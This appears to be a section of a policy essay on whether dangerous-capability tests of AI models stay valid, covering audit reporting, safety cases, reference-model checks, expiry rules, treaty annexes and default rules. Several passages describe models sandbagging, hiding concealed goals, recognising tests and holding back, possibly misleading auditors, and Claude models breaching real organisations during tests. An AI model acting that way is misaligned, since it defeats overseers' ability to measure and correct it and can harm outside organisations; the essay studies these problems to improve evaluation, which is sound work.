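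The hints make the easy test useful for ruling out danger, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw even when shown where it is will probably not find and exploit one unaided. HonestCyberEval may therefore satisfy the assumption of proxy validity better than a harder test would. The hints also cause more false alarms, because a harmless model may succeed with so much help. The approach assumes that the model is trying to succeed. The best models now succeed at far harder hacking tasks, so this cheap first step will rarely be conclusive for them.

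Officials cannot yet apply the principle mechanically. Mougan and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how much information a test must provide to be suitable, and how to weigh that information against the burden on the developer.

### Reporting standards

Some proposals would require evaluators only to explain what they did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts to accompany every evaluation. Evaluators would say who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also give their assumptions, limitations and reasons for their choices. Finally, they would list obsolescence criteria, the changes that would make the findings out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning or use of the model in a new setting.

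Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025 for how fully they covered these topics. They gave 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

| Topic | Reports with some information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the evaluation | 20 | 1.25 |
| Method | 20 | 1.15 |
| Assumptions | 12 | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 7 | 0.35 |
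| Choice and payment of evaluators | 3 | 0.15 |

None of the reports covered assumptions comprehensively, so none would have come close to satisfying Barnett and Thiergart. The scores measure how thorough the reports were, not how good the tests were. A report could earn full marks for review by explaining that nobody had reviewed the work and why.

Government evaluators have begun to agree on similar rules. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada contributed to a series by national AI institutes, asks evaluators to disclose their purpose, method, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It also asks them to show how a model's score compares with those of other models, so that readers can see whether the test is saturated. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another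 model's score of 87 may not be a real improvement.

The Canadian post also suggests that evaluators keep some questions private so they can compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. A much higher public score would be a sign that the public questions had leaked into training. Evaluators should describe how they built and checked the data, but withhold details that would help attackers.

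Such rules cost little and would have exposed several of the faults described in earlier sections, including short deadlines and selective reporting. But they only help if someone reads the reports and acts on them.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from conclusions mostly about a particular system to examining the whole organisation. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

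Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and let them rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Accurately labeling each audit's level would help readers who now see only that an audit took place.

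The levels mainly concern the risk that a company misleads its auditors. A model may also mislead them, however much access they have to the company. Brundage and colleagues address this separately. They ask auditors to protect the validity of their evaluations and to choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company prefers.

They also warn that a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. Every finding should therefore state the conditions under which it is valid, and should lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Regulators would then not have to persuade anyone that an old audit no longer counts, which is much of the present difficulty, but this works only if someone monitors the conditions. To stop audits from becoming a box-ticking exercise, Brundage and colleagues propose a body to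 supervise the auditors, similar to the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

### Safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches the developer's evidence to each. For example, the claim that a model will not help a novice make a weapon might rest on the claims that it lacks the ability and that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried. If a test is weak, readers can then see which claim it leaves poorly supported.

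*Declare and Justify* is in effect a rule for one kind of safety case, in which the developer argues that its model is incapable of harm. A full safety case can also rely on safeguards and monitoring, so it may still hold when a test is no longer valid if those are strong enough. This makes safety cases more flexible than a rule that halts development when one assumption fails, but harder to judge, because a reviewer has to decide how much each part contributes.

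In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case written before training must cover a model that does not exist yet, so it would depend on assumptions like the seven that Barnett and Thiergart list for future models. The developer could reduce this dependence by dividing the run into stages and updating the case after each one, but that helps only if the tests still work at each stage.

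Older industries show that safety cases can become hollow too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. An independent adviser had also failed to catch the errors. A safety case's structure shows reviewers where to look, but they still have to doubt the conclusion enough to check it.

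### Testing the test

All these rules require someone to show that a test works. The most direct evidence is the positive control that Kaur recommends, in which evaluators run the test on reference models known to have the dangerous ability and estimate the miss rate.

If a test catches all 10 reference models, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). To show that the miss rate is below 10%, evaluators need 29 models with no misses, or 46 with one. These figures assume that the models are independent. Running the test 29 times on one model, or once on each of 29 closely related models, gives much weaker evidence.

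In a related exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked four teams to find a model's concealed goal. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This suggests that access matters, but four attempts are far too few to establish a detection rate. A method that finds the goal only a quarter of the time would succeed in at least three of four attempts about 5% of the time.

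Britain's AI Security Institute reported a worse result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Testers could not reliably tell models that deliberately underperformed from models that were less able. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could not identify the deceptive ones on its own. The exercise supports the Code's advice to include fine-tuning in elicitation, and it shows that a tester who relies on ordinary questioning may have a high miss rate without knowing it.

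Reference models can show that a test detects a known ability, but not that the developer has thought of every threat. A model whose makers hid an ability on purpose may also be easier or harder to catch than one that learned to hide it. Evaluators also need independent evidence that each reference model has the ability. This evidence is easier to get for hacking than for biological weapons, where a full demonstration would be a crime.

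Developers could use their own restricted models as references for checking tests. A model like Astra, which found unknown flaws in widely used software, has shown its ability outside any benchmark. If a new hacking test fails to flag such a model, evaluators should not rely on that test to assess the next model. They would have to repeat the check for each new generation of models.

### A sample validity statement

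The evidence that a test is valid could fit on one page. The example below is invented, including the developer (Larkfield), the model (L-4) and the test (Breakwater).

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | L-4 cannot enable a person with basic computer skills to take over the network of a medium-sized company. |
| Decision | Whether to offer L-4 to the public on Larkfield's own servers. |
| Threat model | One person with three months, €20,000 and ordinary commercial software. The claim does not cover expert teams, states or attacks that L-4 starts on its own. |
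| Test | Breakwater has 40 simulated networks, all kept private. A model passes if it takes over fewer than 8. |
| Elicitation | Testers removed L-4's safety training, fine-tuned it on hacking tasks and gave it the best of four agent programs. |
| Result | L-4 took over 2 networks and passed. |
| Miss rate | 3 of 40 reference models with the dangerous ability passed, or 7.5% (95% upper limit: 18%). |
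| Pass rate of safe models | 19 of 20 models known to lack the ability passed, or 95%. |
| Awareness rate | L-4 showed signs of recognising the test in 24 of 200 transcripts, or 12%. |
| Review | An evaluator whom Larkfield did not choose repeated the test and the reference check. |
| The statement lapses if | Larkfield retrains L-4 or gives it new tools; anyone gets L-4 to take over 8 or more networks; the tasks leak; the awareness rate exceeds 20%; Breakwater misses 2 of the next 10 reference models; or someone within the threat model uses L-4 to break into a real company. |

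Readers can use the statement to work out what the pass is worth. They should start with the upper limit of the miss rate, 18%, because 40 reference models leave considerable uncertainty. They should then assume the worst about awareness, namely that a dangerous model always holds back when it recognises the test. By the earlier formula, the overall miss rate is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.18, or about 28%. (This may count some misses twice, since reference models may also have recognised the test.)

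If one model in five is dangerous, L-4 has about a 7% chance of being dangerous even though it passed. A reader who takes the 7.5% miss rate at face value would put that chance at 2%. Under Kaur's rule, the pass would justify release only for someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is at most about 13 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A regulator who puts the ratio at 100 would want more evidence or a more limited release.

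The awareness rate is the least reliable of these figures, because testers counted only visible signs of recognition, and Zhong and colleagues found that the latest models seldom mention what they have noticed. If L-4 recognised the test 40% of the time, the miss rate would be about 51% and the chance of danger about 12%. The reference models may also share ancestors, which would make the upper limit of 18% too optimistic.

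Larkfield could satisfy many testing duties by reporting only that L-4 took over 2 of 40 networks in Breakwater and passed. From the full statement, a regulator can see which number to challenge and that Larkfield has offered no evidence about attacks L-4 might start on its own. Barnett and Thiergart would not let development continue on this statement alone if such attacks were a serious possibility. Under the Code, Larkfield would have to assess that risk separately and would decide for itself whether it was acceptable.

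## Expiry dates, retesting and rules for when no valid test exists

Larkfield's statement lists the events that would cancel it. Few testing duties come with such a list, so developers can rely on old evidence until somebody objects. A rule on expiry has to cover two ways that evidence goes out of date. A test result expires when the model it describes changes, which can be fixed by running the test again. The test itself expires when it no longer measures the risk, and repeating it then gives no useful evidence.

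### Results that outlive the model

New York City accepts an audit of hiring software for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether an audit of a language model stays accurate that long. In each trial, a model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. The name and pronouns signalled gender and origin, and the university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not. Each model judged each of 216 profiles 25 times. Facchini ran the audit three times, in September 2025, a year later and five weeks after that, making 248,400 requests in all.

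Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Its responses had changed, even though the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. Its preference for elite graduates shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for French over white American names, previously 0.30, disappeared. Five weeks later the elite preference was 0.38, so the drop was probably more than noise.

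Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect did under the strictest test. Facchini also can't say what caused the change. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model.

The successors that the four providers offered also favoured elite graduates, though by different amounts. The table gives the average extra investment for a founder from an elite university.

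| Provider | Original model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day and the other pairs a year apart. Only DeepSeek's change is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite and other graduates fell from about €30,400 with the older DeepSeek model to €9,400 with the newer one. But elite graduates' lead in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A rule based only on the sums paid to funded founders would have counted this change as an improvement.

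Facchini also reviewed the public terms and documentation of six companies. Their stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice for the models in the study but gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but nothing in the model's answers indicated it.

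Facchini wants providers to announce model changes and identify the exact model version in every response, and wants regulators to require a new audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. Facchini also proposes auditing whole families of models, because the preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 runs, across five providers.

That last proposal would work badly for dangerous abilities. A bias that every model in a family shares will probably appear in the next one too, but abilities grow. A sixth model may be able to break into a company's network even if the previous five could not, and once one model can, its successors probably can as well. An expiry rule could therefore cancel a pass whenever the model changes and let a failure stand until the developer disproves it.

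### The case for continuing evaluation

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) object to one-off testing altogether. They argue that benchmarks and red-teaming miss later changes because they usually take place before release, and that audits come later but only at intervals. None of these methods shows whether using a system causes better results, because that requires a control group. The paper also describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it.

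One proposal sets out three levels of continuing evaluation, based on existing American law on government performance and purchasing. Agencies would report measurable results for all their AI projects every year. Where more is at stake, suppliers would monitor the quality of their systems throughout the contract and supply the evidence. The highest-stakes projects would need pilots or randomised trials. In one such trial, staff who handled unemployment benefits in Colorado liked a generative AI tool. The tool improved on historical baselines but did not save time compared with a control group.

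Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the laws they want to build on have a poor record. Since 1993 US federal agencies have had to set goals and report whether they met them, and many learned to choose easy ones. In 2023 the Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days on average and took 218. Its target for 2025 was 215. The border agency's software for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo was "over target" on every measure the agency reported, but none of those measures covered false alarms.

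Continuing evaluation can become as hollow as a single test if the organisation being evaluated chooses the measures. It also has limits for the most serious risks, since nobody can run a randomised trial of whether a model helps people to release a pathogen. For those risks, evaluators have to keep checking the tests themselves. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly calls for continuous reassessment of whether evaluation methods suit new kinds of AI.

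### Fixed dates and triggers

A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce because an official only needs a calendar. Its weakness is that models don't change on schedule. Suppose that changes which make a result out of date happen at random, λ times a year on average, and that a developer retests every *T* years. The probability that a result is still current *t* years after the test is e^(−λ*t*). Averaged over the interval between tests, the share of time during which the developer has a current result is

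(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

With three such changes a year, annual testing provides a current result only about a third of the time.

| Rule | Average tests per year | Share of time with a current result |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1 | 32% |
| Every three months | 4 | 70% |
| Every month | 12 | 88% |
| Every year, plus a retest after each announced change, if providers announce half of them | 2.5 | 66% |

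The rate of three changes a year is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out testing time. Still, the last row shows why Facchini prefers triggers. Retesting after announced changes achieves nearly as much as quarterly testing with fewer tests. If providers announced every change, the developer would always have a current result, except during testing.

Triggers fail when the event goes unnoticed or unreported. A company that buys access to a model may never learn that the provider has changed it, and the provider has no reason to volunteer information that would cancel a favourable result. A law based on triggers therefore has to require the provider to report them, and it still needs a fixed expiry date in case the provider misses or conceals one.

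A test can stop being valid while the model stays the same, so model changes are the wrong trigger for reviewing it. The useful triggers are those in Larkfield's statement that concern the test itself, such as leaked tasks or a failed check against reference models, along with scores close to the maximum. Most of these can go unnoticed for years unless someone looks for them, and the reference check is the only one a regulator can schedule. Setting a fixed date for repeating that check would be more useful than setting one for repeating the test.

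Under a review clause, officials must reconsider a test on a set date, but the test stays in force if they do nothing. Under an expiry clause, the test loses its legal effect on that date unless somebody shows that it still works. An agency with many tests to renew may still approve them all as a matter of routine, much as federal agencies adjusted their goals, unless the clause says what evidence a renewal requires.

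### Updating a treaty

National legislators can amend their own laws, even if slowly, but amending a treaty may require the consent of dozens of governments. Treaty drafters have therefore put the lasting obligations in the main text and the technical details in annexes that members can change more easily.

Shipping law shows how much the amendment procedure matters. Under early maritime treaties, an amendment took effect only after a set share of member governments, usually two thirds, had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency.

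The 1974 version of the convention introduced "tacit acceptance", which treats silence as consent. An amendment to most of the technical annexes takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the member governments object, or the objecting governments account for at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The standard period for objections is two years, and the IMO's safety committee can shorten it to one. In practice, amendments take effect within 18 to 24 months.

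The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a similar short cut by using three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the schedules did not change from April 1997 until June 2020, although published accounts had long claimed that Soviet scientists had studied a more toxic family of nerve agents, the novichoks. Kelle is a former official of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.

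In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a novichok in Salisbury, England. A second poisoning that June killed one person. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to the schedules on 16 October 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021). The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council approved the proposal in January 2019. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, explained at the time that any member could then object within 90 days and force a vote of the whole membership.

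Russia objected, but changed its position once other members had accepted its own additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The members approved the changes on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's director-general notified members on 10 December, starting a 180-day waiting period, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, as OPCW (2019) had announced. Even under the simplified procedure, this was almost 20 months after the proposal and 27 months after the attack. Canada, one of the sponsors, lists the change as in force for itself only from February 2021.

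Kelle warns that a list can never fully implement a general ban. The Convention prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Novichoks were therefore illegal as weapons before they were listed, but they were not subject to the declarations and routine inspections that depend on the lists. In October 2020, the OPCW reported that the poison used on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny that August, two months after the update, was structurally similar to the newly listed agents but was not itself on the list.

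#### What an AI treaty could borrow

An AI treaty could follow the same plan. Its main text would require governments to make developers use tests that are fit for purpose, and an annex would list the tests currently accepted. Tacit acceptance would suit the annex better than the procedure for chemicals, under which one objection forces a vote. It would also avoid a weakness of the nuclear safeguards reform, which binds only the states that joined it. But the treaty would need a substitute for the tonnage rule. If negotiators used computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block any change alone, since by most estimates it has more than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

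Even tacit acceptance would be too slow for updating the tests themselves. If the tasks that leading models can complete keep doubling in length every four months, a test would have to cover tasks 23 to 64 times as long by the time an amendment took effect 18 to 24 months later. Publishing a list of exact tests would also help developers train their models for them.

The annex could instead set the highest acceptable miss rate and describe how to check it. A technical body could then replace tests confidentially, without an amendment. Governments would have to trust this body, because its choice of tests could keep a national champion's model off the market. They might agree more readily if a state could appeal after a new test came into use, with the new test staying in force during the appeal.

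The Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests keeping a general obligation alongside the list. Without one, a developer whose model passed every listed test could claim compliance even if everyone knew of a danger the list left out.

### Four defaults

No procedure can renew a test that nobody knows how to build, so a testing duty needs a default rule for what happens while no valid test exists. That rule determines who bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

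| Default | Example | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presume that the model is dangerous | OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | The developer, which must add safeguards |
| Halt development or release | Anthropic's pledge, until February 2026 | The developer and its customers |
| Postpone the duty | The EU's rules for high-risk systems | People whom the system could harm |
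| Accept other evidence | Staff surveys and expert judgement | People whom the system could harm, if the evidence is wrong |

#### Presuming danger

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said in its system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level and was applying the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May.

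OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level for cyber risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September, more than three weeks after the presumption had put controls in place.

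If developers must assume that a model has a dangerous ability and apply safeguards whenever no valid test exists, passing a worthless test gains them nothing. A developer that dislikes the safeguards then has a reason to build a test good enough to show that they are unnecessary. A law could add an expiry date by applying this rule whenever no test for a given risk has passed a reference check in the past six months.

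Presuming that a model is dangerous works only if suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI can filter biological questions and limit hacking tools to vetted users, but nobody has comparable safeguards for a model that might deceive its own developer. A developer that presumes its model is High also still has to show that it isn't Critical, and tests for those more extreme abilities are harder to build. The presumption is voluntary for now, so each developer decides for itself when it can no longer rule danger out.

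#### Halting

If no safeguard is good enough, the remaining way to protect the public is to stop development. Anthropic followed this logic when it pledged in its safety policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would also stop work when a developer could not justify its tests.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might only let less careful ones overtake it. An objection is that the company will rarely have to pause, because nobody has a significant lead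 in a close race. A company's promise to halt is least reliable when competition is fiercest. A law would not depend on one company's restraint, though less careful companies in other countries might still overtake the ones it covered.

In July 2026 Anthropic halted the external evaluations of its models' hacking ability after finding that models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Anthropic was plainly right to stop tests that breached real organisations, but the halt also prevented outsiders from producing new evidence about one of the main risks, for reasons unrelated to whether the tests were valid.

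Most testing duties do not cover cases where the test itself is dangerous. A developer that suspends such a test may be in breach, while one that substitutes a harmless but uninformative test complies. A better rule would allow the suspension and presume the system dangerous until testing resumes.

#### Postponing the duty

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices, were to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The main official reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The delay did not affect the testing duty in Article 55.

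Postponing a duty avoids false reassurance, because no company can claim to have met a duty that does not yet apply. But it protects nobody in the meantime, and the systems remain on sale. The European Commission first proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with the later dates as a backstop. That would have let companies delay the duties by working slowly on the standards, which their own staff help to write. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but if the standards are late again, the evidence the duty was meant to produce will be late too.

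#### Accepting other evidence

Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, according to the model's system card (February 2026). METR also had to rely on judgement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

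People who work with a model every day may notice limits that a test misses, but they can badly misjudge its effects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, found that 16 programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, so the 19% is out of date, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging such effects. In Colorado, too, staff approval came with no measurable time saving. Employees of an AI company also own shares in it, and may hesitate to give an answer that would delay its next model.

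Regulators could reduce these problems by also surveying outside experts, and by asking every respondent about earlier models whose abilities are now known. Respondents who failed to see that an earlier model could find software flaws should have little influence on the judgement of the next one. A safety case can combine such evidence with safeguards, but a claim supported only by the survey is weak.

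#### Who wants a valid test

Each default also affects who gains from better tests. If the law presumes danger or requires a halt, a developer needs a valid test to escape the restrictions, so it will pay for reference models and may exaggerate how well its test works. If the law postpones the duty or accepts a survey, the developer is better off while no valid test exists, so it has little reason to fund one and some reason to emphasise how immature the science is. A regulator can check an exaggerated claim about a particular test much more easily than it can prove that a company could have built a test and chose not to.

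### Is a weak test better than none?

Defenders of existing testing duties can object that all this undervalues weak tests. Even if a pass means little, the duty gives evaluators access to models, obliges companies to keep records and pays for skilled staff. If the duty disappeared, these would too, and a government that later found a better test would have nobody to run it.

Some evidence supports the objection. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute and narrowed the institute's purpose, and layoffs threatened the parent agency, NIST. By the time NIST published a report on the pilot of a programme to test AI in realistic use, two of the report's eight authors had left the agency. Ho and colleagues found no public sign that the programme was continuing. They had also held up another federal office as a model for evaluating AI, but that office, which had completed more than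 120 evaluations since 2015, no longer exists.

A test that no longer supports a decision about safety can still show that something has changed, provided someone keeps running it in the same way. Facchini could show that GPT-4.1 had changed only because the exact prompts from 2025 had survived. The first audit did not record which model version had answered, which limits the conclusions.

Whether the pass does more good than harm depends on what would happen without the test. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a weak test with a miss rate of 0.8 flags 40 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. If every model would otherwise be released without restrictions, the weak test is an improvement because it stops 40 dangerous models, though it also delays 40 safe ones.

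For anyone who takes severe harm seriously, using the weak test is worse than presuming danger and putting safeguards on all 1,000 models. The test spares 760 safe models unnecessary safeguards, but it also lets 160 dangerous ones be released without them. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is less than 4.75 times as bad as restricting a safe one needlessly, the same limit that Kaur's rule gave for a pass on this test.

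So a weak test is better than none where the law would otherwise do nothing, as in most countries today, but not where a cautious default would apply instead. The example may also overstate the value of a weak test, because it assumes that a pass never leads anyone to relax. A hospital or a minister who hears that a model has passed may drop precautions that they would have kept if nobody had tested it.

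Weak tests also take up scarce time. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and any time spent on a benchmark that was no longer informative would have left less for methods that might have found something. Where evaluators are few, repeating old tests in full may leave nobody free to write new ones.

Most of the benefits raised in the objection do not depend on a pass having legal effect. As under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, a law could still attach consequences to failing an expired test while giving a pass no legal effect. It could also continue to require access, records and trained evaluators, and the presumption of danger would remain whatever the score. Evaluators could run a small random sample of the old test's tasks, enough to preserve a comparison with earlier models without taking up much of their time.

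This would be harder where testing is voluntary, because a company may lose interest if a good result can no longer reassure anyone. An evaluator without legal powers may reasonably accept some risk of false reassurance in return for access. It can limit the damage by publishing the miss rate beside the result, so readers know the test would have missed four out of five dangerous models.
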